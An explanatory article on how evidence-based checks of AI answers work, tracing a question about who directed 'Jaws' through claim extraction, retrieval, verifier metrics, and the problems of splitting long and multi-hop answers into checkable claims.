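# Do evidence checks built for short answers work on long and multi-step answers?

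## How a short answer is checked against retrieved evidence

AI systems that answer questions sometimes produce false answers that read just like true ones, a failure known as hallucination. A common safeguard is a retrieval-grounded check, or a check for short, in which a program retrieves documents relevant to the answer from the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, then judges the answer against them and returns a verdict. Developers use checks to compare models. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), they also use the judging step as a reward signal when they train models to be more factual.

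Most evidence checks were built for short factual questions, where the answer is a name, a date or a number. People now also ask AI systems for longer answers, such as a page on a medical condition, and for answers that combine facts from several documents. A check that works well on short answers may or may not work well on these, and knowing how it handles short answers helps explain why.

### One question from start to finish

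Suppose an AI system answers the question "Who directed *Jaws*?" with "Steven Spielberg". A name alone is neither true nor false, so the checking program first combines the question and answer into a claim, "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*." A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the program checks as one unit.

The program then sends the claim, or keywords from it, to a search engine, which returns passages. Some may be irrelevant, because *Jaws* is also a novel, a theme-park ride and a character in the James Bond films. Suppose the search returns three passages. The first is the opening of an encyclopedia article, which names Spielberg as the director of the 1975 film. The second is about *Jaws 2*, the 1978 sequel, which Jeannot Szwarc directed. The third covers the making of the first film and mentions Dick Richards, whom the producers had lined up to direct it before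 they dropped him.

The claim and the retrieved passages then go to the verifier, which judges whether the passages support the claim. The verifier is now usually a prompted language model or a smaller model trained for the task. A claim counts as supported if the passages state or entail it. The encyclopedia passage states this claim directly, so the verifier returns "supported", and the check passes the answer as correct.

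Now suppose the system had answered "Jeannot Szwarc". The passage about the sequel contains his name, the word "directed" and the word "Jaws", so a verifier that relied on matching words would accept the claim. A better verifier has to distinguish the two films. The answer "Dick Richards" could mislead a word-matching verifier in a similar way.

The verifier checks an answer only against the retrieved passages, so it directly measures faithfulness, which is agreement with those passages whether or not they are right. It measures factuality, which is agreement with what is true in the world, only as far as the search finds good documents. If the search had returned only an old news item that named Richards as the director, "Dick Richards" would be faithful but false, and "Steven Spielberg" would be true but unsupported. A set of answers can get the same total score for faithfulness and factuality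 even when the two differ on individual answers. Suppose the documents support nine of ten answers, but one of those nine repeats a document's mistake, and the tenth is true although no document mentions it. Both scores are nine out of ten, but they disagree about two of the answers.

### Checking against an answer key

Many well-known tests of short answers don't use retrieval for grading. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Each question has a reference answer (Michio Sugeno, in this case). A language model compares the system's answer with the reference and grades it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters, likewise gives the judge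 the question, the reference and the candidate answer, but no documents.

In SimpleQA, people handled the evidence before grading. One annotator wrote each question and linked a web page that supported the answer, a second answered the question independently, and the developers kept the question only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. The grader only has to compare two short strings, which is easy to do well. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two.

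The answer key can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of around 3% from a third round of annotation on 1,000 questions. Some of the errors arise because reputable sources contradict each other, as they do on the date when Richard Nixon retired from the Navy Reserve. Another team built *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 prompts, partly because some reference answers in the original were wrong.

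An answer key cannot replace a check against evidence, for two reasons. Someone has to have written the key, which rules out most of what users ask. The key also covers only the facts it contains. Under the SimpleQA definitions, an answer is correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, so "Steven Spielberg, who was born in Cleveland" would pass against the key "Steven Spielberg". Under the prompt in *Cortex*, the judge should fail an answer that adds a false claim, but its input doesn't include Spielberg's birthplace, so it could catch this error only from prior knowledge. A check with retrieval can search for the birthplace.

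### Where the procedure came from

The idea is older than language models of the current kind. In 2002 Magnini, Negri and colleagues, in *Is It the Right Answer?*, set out to validate the answers of question-answering systems with a web search engine. They described the move from question and answer to claim in the form it still has: to validate "Washington" as the capital of the USA is to estimate the truth of "The capital of the USA is Washington". Their program did not read any pages, though. It counted them. It ran one search for the keywords of the question, one for the answer, and one for both within ten words of each other, and computed a score such as

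score = pages(question near answer) × N ÷ (pages(question) × pages(answer)),

where N is the largest number of pages that the engine could return. The score is roughly how many times more often question and answer turn up together than they would by chance. For the question of which US river people know as Big Muddy, "Mississippi River" scored 55.5, and every wrong candidate scored below 1. On 2,726 question-answer pairs from a public competition, the best variant of the score agreed with the human judges 81.25% of the time. A baseline that accepted an answer if it appeared in the top ten documents managed 52.99%. Counting has an obvious weakness, which is that a man whom the producers dropped from a film will also turn up near its title quite often.

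Four years later the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a European series of shared tests for search systems, replaced counting with a test of entailment in its *Answer Validation Exercise*. The organisers turned each question and answer into an affirmative sentence and paired it with the snippet of text that the answering system had given as its source. Participants' programs had to decide whether the snippet entailed the sentence. Modern verifiers do the same job, but with a search for evidence first.

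*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) restored the search step, requiring programs to find evidence in Wikipedia themselves, and used a much larger set of claims. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering many of them, then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The baseline retrieved documents by word overlap, picked sentences from them, and ran an entailment model on those sentences. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, where guessing would give about 33%. When scoring also required the right evidence for supported and refuted claims, the figure fell to 31.87%, so more than a third of the baseline's correct labels came without the evidence that would justify them. Later systems score far higher, but readers still need to know whether a reported accuracy counts labels alone or also requires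 the right evidence.

The third label also takes care to apply. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators not to treat "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. By the same standard, a passage that names Spielberg as the director of *Jaws* refutes "Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws*" only if we assume the film had a single director. People make that assumption without noticing, and annotators will differ on when a passage refutes a claim.

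*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines when a source supports a statement. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's running example, a paragraph gives the musician George Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). The paragraph supports the statement that he was 25 at the time, even though it never gives his age, so the definition allows a little arithmetic and common sense. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded factuality, taking the source as given and leaving its quality for other methods to assess.

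### Measuring how good a check is

A check makes two kinds of mistake, and one accuracy figure hides the difference. Suppose that a check runs on 100 short answers, of which 20 are wrong, with these results:

| | Check flags the answer | Check passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags as wrong, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Because correct claims are much more common than wrong ones, even a 10% false alarm rate means that 8 of the 23 flags are false alarms.

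The check's accuracy is 87%, but a check that passed everything would still score 80%, so researchers often prefer macro F1. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of items the check correctly gives that label, divided by the number it gives the label plus the number that truly have it. For "wrong" that is 30 ÷ (23 + 20), or 0.70, and for "correct" it is 144 ÷ (77 + 80), or 0.92. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.81, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The check that passes everything gets 0 for "wrong" and 0.89 for "correct", for a macro F1 of 0.44.

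Many verifiers return a score instead of a label, and whoever runs the check picks the cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a verifier separates wrong answers from correct ones without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random correct one, and random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

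All of these measures need trustworthy labels, and the labels are not that good. Seo and colleagues pooled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, each a document and a statement that the document does or does not support. After screening by language models and manual review, they judged 117 of the examples mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. When they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model trained as a verifier, dropped from second place to fifth. The best model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached a macro F1 of 86.0 out of 100. Those models are well over a year old and newer ones may do better, but a gap of two or three points between verifiers still means little unless somebody has cleaned the data.

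### A current method

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current form of the procedure, a validation layer for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The layer adds a repair step, so a doubtful answer gets a second try before the user receives it.

PAVE retrieves passages as usual, then uses a language model to extract a list of short, self-contained facts relevant to the question. For the *Jaws* question, the list might include "Steven Spielberg directed the 1975 film *Jaws*" and "Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws 2*". The model drafts an answer with a brief rationale from this list alone. A separate prompt gives the whole draft a single score, from 0 to 1, for how well the facts support it. PAVE does not split the draft into parts as it does the evidence. If the score reaches a fixed threshold τ, the draft becomes the final answer; otherwise, the model revises it.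 This takes three calls to the model, or four with a revision. The system records the facts, the draft, the score and the final answer so that a person can trace errors to the step where they occurred.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and used the same retriever throughout. On 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a short span of text from a passage, accuracy rose from 62.4% with plain retrieval to 95.1% with the method. Scoring the draft against the raw passages, without the list of facts, gave only 63.6%. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.3%.

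The gain on SQuAD is suspiciously large, and much of it may come from answer format. In a sample of 100 questions, the median answer was 71 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the variant that scored raw passages and 2 tokens for PAVE, the same as the median reference answer. If the labelling marked down long answers that contained the right span, brevity alone would raise the score, and the paper has no experiment that separates brevity from better checking. It also doesn't report the value of τ or the share of drafts sent for revision. The effect is small on PubMedQA, where every answer is one word and format can make little difference. Huang and colleagues call the work preliminary and warn that retrieved evidence can be outdated or biased, so an answer with a high support score can be faithful to the evidence but factually wrong.

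### Four conditions that short answers usually meet

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. There is a parallel question about checks, which is whether they transfer, meaning that they keep the same accuracy on a kind of answer for which nobody developed them. Two extensions of the *Jaws* question show what could go wrong. One is a request for a paragraph about the film, to which a system might reply:

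> *Jaws* is a 1975 thriller that Steven Spielberg directed from a novel by Peter Benchley. He shot most of it on Martha's Vineyard. The mechanical sharks often broke down, so he suggested the animal's presence with John Williams's music. It became the highest-grossing film in history and held that record until *E.T.*

This is a small example of a long-form answer, which runs a paragraph or more and makes many claims. All of it is true except the end, because *Star Wars* took the record in 1977. The other extension is the question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?", and the answer is Cincinnati. This is a multi-hop question, which requires combining facts from two or more places.

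"Steven Spielberg", as an answer to the original question, makes one claim. Developers of short-answer tests deliberately keep each item to one claim. Thorne and colleagues asked their annotators for claims about a single fact, and the results averaged 9.4 tokens. The paragraph makes about nine claims, depending on how one counts, and it must be split into separate claims, a step called decomposition, before a verifier can judge them one at a time.

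A short answer can also be understood on its own once it is combined with its question, but a sentence from the middle of a longer text often needs the surrounding text. "He shot most of it on Martha's Vineyard" is useless as a search query and impossible to judge until somebody replaces "he" and "it", which is called decontextualisation. How common the problem is depends on the material, but when Seo and colleagues had a language model screen statements from their 14 datasets, it rejected about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable without context. One rejected statement began with "This" and didn't show what the word referred to.

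One passage can settle most short questions. *EX-FEVER* (2023) reports that over 87% of FEVER claims rest on a single Wikipedia article. Other datasets are harder by design. For *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) wrote claims that need up to four articles. A step is one statement in a written chain of reasoning, either a fact taken from evidence or an inference from earlier steps. The Cincinnati answer rests on three steps: Spielberg directed *Jaws*; Spielberg was born in Cincinnati; so the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati. A system may also take a shortcut, reaching the right answer without making all the hops. An encyclopedia article on Spielberg mentions both *Jaws* and Cincinnati, and a program can connect the two words without establishing who directed the film.

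Short test questions meet these conditions partly because test developers select for them. Wei and colleagues would not accept "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so they had their annotators ask for a city or a company instead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of short questions limited to facts that are stable or tied to a stated time, and that Wikipedia explicitly supports. Users don't screen their questions this way, so some of their short questions will break the conditions.

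Finally, when an answer makes a single claim, the verdict on the claim is also the verdict on the answer. The *Jaws* paragraph has one false claim among nine, and it is not obvious whether a check should report "89% supported" or "wrong". On the multi-hop question, a system could reach the correct answer, Cincinnati, through false steps by writing that Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws* and was born in Cincinnati. A check of the final answer alone would miss those errors.

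## Splitting a long answer into claims that can be checked

The usual way to check a text such as the *Jaws* paragraph is to turn it back into short answers, which researchers call decompose-then-verify. A language model splits the text into claims, the program retrieves evidence for each claim, and a verifier judges each claim against its evidence. The program then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole text. The simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

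A language model writes the claims, and it can lose or change part of the answer's meaning. If the split were perfect, a check built for short answers would need little further change, because the verifier would receive only short, clear claims.

### FActScore, SAFE (2024) and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the approach with *FActScore*, a method for checking biographies written by language models. Its prompt gives a model eight worked examples and asks it to break each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. The method keeps every statement and checks it against Wikipedia, which suits biographies because each has one subject and the right article is easy to find.

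Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) to check more than biographies. It uses Google Search as its source and adds two steps after extraction. First, a language model rewrites each claim to replace vague references such as "he" or "the film". Then it decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check, and the program discards it if not. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who examined both methods in *VERISCORE*, found that the relevance step also discarded claims that a search could have settled. The extra steps were slow too. With GPT-4 and no parallel processing, 100 claims took 35 minutes.

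VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. It extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as those describing one event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, for a reader to identify it. This excludes advice, fiction and opinion. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and the verifier checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 per sentence from its short stories.

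Song and colleagues showed three annotators the claims that VeriScore and SAFE (2024) had extracted from the same 120 texts. The annotators preferred the SAFE (2024) list in only 26 of 360 judgements. They objected to entries such as "3.2 is a number", and to four overlapping claims in a row about Longwood House, starting with the claim that it is a place. The design of the comparison somewhat favours VeriScore, because the annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimise. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE (2024) without its relevance step to save time and money.

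### The *Jaws* paragraph split by hand

The middle column below is a literal split of the paragraph. The right-hand column shows the same claims after decontextualisation.

| | Literal split | Rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Jaws* is a 1975 film. | (no change) |
| 2 | *Jaws* is a thriller. | (no change) |
| 3 | Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. | (no change) |
| 4 | *Jaws* comes from a novel by Peter Benchley. | (no change) |
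| 5 | He shot most of it on Martha's Vineyard. | Steven Spielberg shot most of *Jaws* on Martha's Vineyard. |
| 6 | The mechanical sharks often broke down. | The mechanical sharks in *Jaws* often broke down during filming. |
| 7 | He suggested the animal's presence with John Williams's music. | Because the mechanical sharks often broke down, Steven Spielberg suggested the shark's presence in *Jaws* with John Williams's music. |
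| 8 | It became the highest-grossing film in history. | *Jaws* became the highest-grossing film in history. |
| 9 | It held that record until *E.T.* | *Jaws* held the record for highest-grossing film until *E.T.* |

The first four claims are as easy to check as the answer to "Who directed *Jaws*?" Claim 9, the false one, is just as easy to check once it is rewritten to name the film and the record.

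Claim 7 is harder to check because, even after the split, it covers the breakdowns, the director's choice, the composer and a cause. Splitting it again would give the verifier easier claims, but it would also remove the word "because", so the verifier could not catch a false causal link between true facts.

A long answer has no single correct list of claims, and two models that follow the same method will produce different lists. Song and colleagues trained a smaller model to copy GPT-4's extractions. The two models' wording was identical in 43.7% of 300 pairs of claims that were compared, and most of the remaining wording overlapped.

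### What gets lost or changed

Claims produced with the FActScore prompt can still contain pronouns. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it produced "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing whose credits they are. The verifier may reject a true claim because the claim doesn't identify its subject, or accept a false one because it is true of somebody else. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give an example of the second error in *DNDSCORE*. The claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor passed the check, but failed once it was rewritten to name the sitcom, *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry was not the lead.

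Rewriting introduces its own errors. In the *Jaws* paragraph, the last man named before "He shot most of it on Martha's Vineyard" is the novelist, Peter Benchley. A rewriter could replace "he" with Benchley's name, and the check would then count the rewriter's mistake as an error in the answer. Wanner and colleagues found a rewriting error in a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The split produced the true claim "He began his wrestling career", but the rewritten version added an alias that belongs to a different wrestler. The verifier accepted the short claim and rejected the rewritten one.

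Medical answers contain many conditions, which a prompt designed for biographies tends to drop. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran the FActScore prompt on answers to patients' questions. One sentence stated that a patient might be advised to see a specialist if certain tests were rare or uncommon. The model extracted "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first two present the condition as fact. The third omits the condition and doesn't make clear who "they" are. Verifying these claims, even perfectly, would not check the answer, because the answer never made them.

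Huang and colleagues wrote a new prompt with instructions against each kind of error and eight medical examples. It also turns commands into statements, since "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is neither true nor false. Two annotators then labelled the claims from three answers by hand:

| Method | Claims extracted | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 |

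Three answers are far too few for reliable error rates, and the same team wrote both the MedScore prompt and the definition of a valid claim. Still, the counts are consistent with a larger test on 300 answers, which a language model had expanded from replies by verified doctors. In that test, FActScore extracted an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 of the answers.

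VeriScore extracts few bad claims partly because it leaves a lot out. It extracted no claims from 54% of a second set of health answers, which ordinary users had written for Yahoo! Answers. One of the answers that yielded no claims mentioned starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight, advised against them, and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. MedScore extracted three claims from that answer. Leaving out advice makes sense when it is a matter of taste, but patients often act on the advice in a medical answer.

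The splitting method has a large effect on the final score. Huang and colleagues checked the same 300 doctor-based answers against a collection of medical texts, using the same verifier for both splitting methods. The average score was 45% with FActScore's claims and 63% with MedScore's.

A splitter can also leave several facts in one claim. Suppose it keeps the last sentence of the *Jaws* paragraph whole, and the search returns a page that confirms the record but doesn't mention when it ended. A lenient verifier would mark the whole sentence as supported. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" needs evidence for the founder, the year and the state. A verifier may not always follow this rule. The one that Song and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 0.84 against human labels, but that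 figure covers all kinds of claims, so the verifier could be wrong more often on half-supported ones.

Some claims can't be split into shorter ones without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A program can check that he won the title and that he has the reputation, but neither fact establishes that the title solidified the reputation. Another example is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

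Such claims are common in explanations. Song and colleagues sampled 200 FActScore claims from biographies and 200 claims that GPT-4 had extracted from its own answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The biography claims averaged 7 words, with a maximum of 18, which makes them about as short as those in FEVER, an older set of single-fact claims. The claims from the explanatory answers averaged 12 words, with a maximum of 25. Long claims also tend to end without a clear verdict. When annotators compared 320 claims from several kinds of text with search results, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted. For nearly all the rest, the search results left at least part of the claim unsettled.

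### Whether to rewrite before or after splitting

Splitting removes information from a claim, while decontextualisation adds information back, so the two steps work against each other. Wanner and colleagues describe what goes wrong when either step comes first.

If the program splits the answer before rewriting the claims, the rewriting can add facts to a claim that contained only one. In one of their examples, "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" becomes "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland, gained recognition in the mid-1990s." The verifier must then also check where Neeson comes from, and it may reject the claim because of a mistake in the added words, as happened with the wrestler.

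If the program rewrites each sentence to add identifying details before splitting it, the splitter turns those details into separate claims every time. In a biography of Dr. Dre, several claims amounted to "Dr. Dre was a rapper", and some survived a filter that Wanner and colleagues used to remove duplicates. Repeated easy claims can inflate the score. The split can also remove the added details, so that a claim about one of two people with the same name becomes ambiguous again.

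Wanner and colleagues address this by keeping both versions. Their splitting method, DnD, uses a single call to a language model to produce short claims, each paired with its rewritten form. Their verification method, DnDScore, gives the verifier each pair and the source document. The verifier must judge only the short claim, using the rewritten form to work out what it refers to. For the wrestler, the verifier accepted "He began his wrestling career" despite the wrong alias in the rewritten form.

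They tried the different orders on biographies written by 12 language models, with Wikipedia as the source. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the verifier accepted. "With context" means the verifier judged the short claim alongside a longer version or, in the first row, alongside the original sentence.

| How the program made the claims | Claims judged alone | Claims judged with context |
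|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0 | 41.5 |
| Split, then rewrite | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| Rewrite, then split | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| Both in one call (DnD) | 35.9 short, 47.7 rewritten | 51.6 |

The same biographies get factuality scores anywhere from 33% to 61.5% depending on how they are split into claims, which most readers of a score will never be told. Duplicate claims explain little of the highest score. Filtering them out removed almost half of the claims in that condition but lowered the score only to 59.2%.

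It is harder to say which figure is closest to the truth. With DnD, adding context changed the verdict on 17% of the short claims, almost all from unsupported to supported. This could be because vague wording had been causing false alarms or because the extra text made the verifier more lenient. Human labels for the changed verdicts would show which explanation is right, but Wanner and colleagues rely on worked examples. Their verifier was also a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and a better one might need less context to identify what a claim is about.

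### When splitting helps the verifier and when it hurts

All of these methods assume that verifiers do better on small claims. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) questioned this in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. According to the summary of their result in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones because it makes the claims simpler. A strong verifier can already handle a sentence with three facts, so it gains little from the split and still loses accuracy when the splitter makes mistakes.

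Lu and colleagues measured the best claim size for several verifiers. They started with single facts from the FActScore biographies and repeatedly merged claims in pairs to get claims with 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts. For each size they recorded the verifier's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Confidence correlated closely with accuracy (r = 0.88). With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts, an older Llama model on pairs, and a small model trained for the task on groups of four. A splitting prompt that suits one verifier can therefore produce claims of the wrong size for another.

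Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide, claim by claim, whether to split again, and rewarded it when the verifier's confidence rose. On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity AI's biographies, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was on average 0.12 higher with the network than with fixed prompts. On ChatGPT's biographies the results were mixed. For four-fact claims with retrieval, accuracy was 0.65 with the network and 0.84 with the FActScore prompt, even though the verifier's confidence was slightly higher with the network. They suggest that the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the verifier.

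A simpler explanation may be that the methods differ in how many claims they reject. Under their rule, a claim counts as true only if every piece of it passes, so a method that makes more pieces tends to reject more claims. On the four-fact claims, several of the fixed prompts have the same accuracy, 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for Perplexity AI. This suggests that the check was giving every claim the same verdict, probably "false". If so, most of the ChatGPT claims were false and most of the Perplexity AI claims were true. A method that rejected fewer claims would then lose accuracy on the ChatGPT claims and gain it on the Perplexity AI claims, whether or not it was any better at telling true from false.

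The clearest evidence against splitting comes from Zheng and Lee (2025). In *Reasoning-CV* they ran the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, the small trained verifier, on multi-hop claims from HoVer. They supplied the right evidence each time. In one condition MiniCheck judged the whole claim, and in the other it judged the pieces that the FActScore prompt produced, all of which had to pass. The scores are macro F1 out of 100:

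| Hops in the claim | Whole claim | Split claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 53.1 |

Splitting lowered scores every time, and the loss grew from about 4 points to about 14 as the claims became more complex. Some of the loss came from bad splits. For example, GPT-4o with the FActScore prompt took the sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" and extracted the claim that Ronaldo has a team. Verifier errors probably also add up across the pieces. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, then a true sentence split into six pieces fails about 26% of the time. A multi-hop claim also depends on the links between its parts, and the FActScore prompt does nothing to preserve them.

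Zheng and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason through the whole claim in a single call before giving a verdict. It scored 83.0 on the four-hop claims, above the 79.6 of o1-preview, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, though the smaller model had the advantage of training on claims from HoVer. It still goes through the facts one at a time, but it has access to the full sentence throughout and doesn't need a separate program to rewrite anything.

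These results apply to single sentences with the evidence already at hand, so they don't cover two of the main reasons for splitting a page-long answer. Different claims need different searches, and readers of the verdict usually want to know which statement is wrong.

A better splitter can recover some of the loss. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the checkable part of a sentence, rewrite it to stand alone, note relations such as cause and time, and only then extract claims. The training rewarded correct final verdicts and well-formed claims. They compared it with other splitters on biographies and on longer answers from chatbots:

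| Splitting method | Average claims per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Method of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Lu and colleagues' method used the verifier it was designed for, so its row differs in more than the splitting. The comparison between the two prompts is more informative, with VeriScore's prompt scoring about 4 points higher than FActScore's while producing roughly a third as many claims. The trained splitter adds another 2 points, but mislabelled test data can produce a difference of about that size.

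Results are much worse on the longest texts in the comparison, which are answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Magomere and colleagues report balanced accuracy of 50.2% for the FActScore prompt and 52.2% for the VeriScore prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers that a check flags and the share of correct answers that it passes, so 50% is chance. The low scores could come from combining verdicts rather than from bad splitting, because each answer produced dozens of claims and the check had to turn the verdicts on them into one.

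### How often a newer model splits badly

Most of the failures above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, August 2026) reports more favourable results. Its method checks answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts they cite, and gives more weight to claims that could harm an animal if wrong. Gemini 3 Flash splits the answers into claims and is given the preceding text back to the last heading, which is considerably more context than VeriScore's window provides.

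Kartáč and colleagues read 120 randomly chosen segments, most of them about a sentence long, along with the claims the model had extracted from them. They found problems in 11. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, the split was incomplete in three, a reference remained vague in two, and the claims were uninformative in one. They found no invented claims and no omissions. They corrected the 11 by hand and ran the rest of the check again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by an average of 0.07 for those segments, or 0.006 across all 120.

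This is very different from the medical results, where only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid. The newer model and the extra context probably explain much of the difference. The material is also easier, since these answers are mostly factual statements with citations, while replies to patients' questions on Reddit and Yahoo! are much looser. The two teams also counted different things as errors, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure improvement.

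An error rate of 9% per segment also adds up over a long answer. If errors fall independently, an answer with 20 segments has about an 85% chance of containing at least one flawed split. Most flawed splits would hardly change the score, but the average is little help in judging a single claim where a small shift in meaning affects a dose. The 9% estimate comes from only 120 segments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The method's developers also did the checking themselves.

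The test was also easier in one respect than a check that has to find its own evidence. The verifier compared each claim only with the excerpts that its segment cited, which averaged 128 characters, so no claim had to serve as a search query. A vague "it" in a claim does little harm when the verifier already has the right excerpt, but the same word in a query can lead the search to the wrong documents.

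## Finding and judging evidence spread over several documents

A check must find evidence for each claim and judge the claim against it. One search usually returns a passage that is enough to judge a claim like "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*". When a claim needs facts from several documents, the search may miss one of the documents, or the verifier may combine the facts wrongly even if the search finds them all.

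### Searches that depend on earlier results

Suppose a system answers "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" with "Cincinnati" and gives no reasoning. The checking program combines the question and answer into the claim "The director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati." The claim doesn't need splitting, but it leaves out Spielberg's name, which would make a good search query. A page about his childhood may give his birthplace without mentioning *Jaws*. A web search may still find such a page for a famous director, but it probably won't for an obscure one.

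Searching twice is more reliable. The program searches for the director of *Jaws*, finds Steven Spielberg's name in the results, and then searches for his birthplace. It can't write the second query until it has read the first results.

An early mistake therefore spoils the later steps. If the first search returns only the passage about *Jaws 2*, the program may wrongly identify Jeannot Szwarc as the director. It then searches for Szwarc's birthplace, finds that he was born in Paris, and rejects "Cincinnati". Both documents are accurate, and nothing in the second search reveals the mistake.

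Evidence is easier to find for an answer that spells out its reasoning. "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and he was born in Cincinnati" names the director, so the program can search for his birthplace and for the film's director at the same time. But the program then relies on the answer to name the right person. If the answer were "Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws*, and he was born in Paris", the birthplace search would confirm that Szwarc was born in Paris, and only the search on the director could expose the error.

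The methods for long answers differ in how well they can follow such a chain. VeriScore sends one query per claim, so a single search has to find all the evidence for that claim. SAFE (2024) makes five searches per claim, and a language model writes each query after reading the earlier results, so it can look up the director first and the birthplace next.

### The chance of finding every document

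Even a program that writes good queries will sometimes miss a document. If it finds each document with probability 0.9, and the misses are independent, the chance of finding all of them falls quickly:

| Documents needed | Chance of finding all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 = 90% |
| 2 | 0.9² = 81% |
| 3 | 0.9³ = 73% |
| 4 | 0.9⁴ = 66% |

Some claims in HoVer, a dataset of multi-hop claims from Wikipedia, need evidence from four articles. If a check has a 90% chance of finding each article, independently of the others, it would lack part of the evidence for about a third of these claims. To find all four articles 90% of the time, it would need to find each one about 97% of the time.

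Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the web covers a topic poorly, several of the documents may be missing at once, and when each document leads to the next, missing the first often means missing the rest. The program would find all four documents 90% of the time if the misses always coincided, and 60% of the time if they never did.

The loss mainly affects true claims. The check needs all the evidence to confirm a claim that joins four facts, but one document may be enough to refute it, because one false fact makes the whole claim false. If the check flags every claim it can't confirm, even a perfect verifier would wrongly flag 34% of true four-document claims in this example. A verifier that accepted 90% of true claims when it had all the evidence would accept only 59% of them here.

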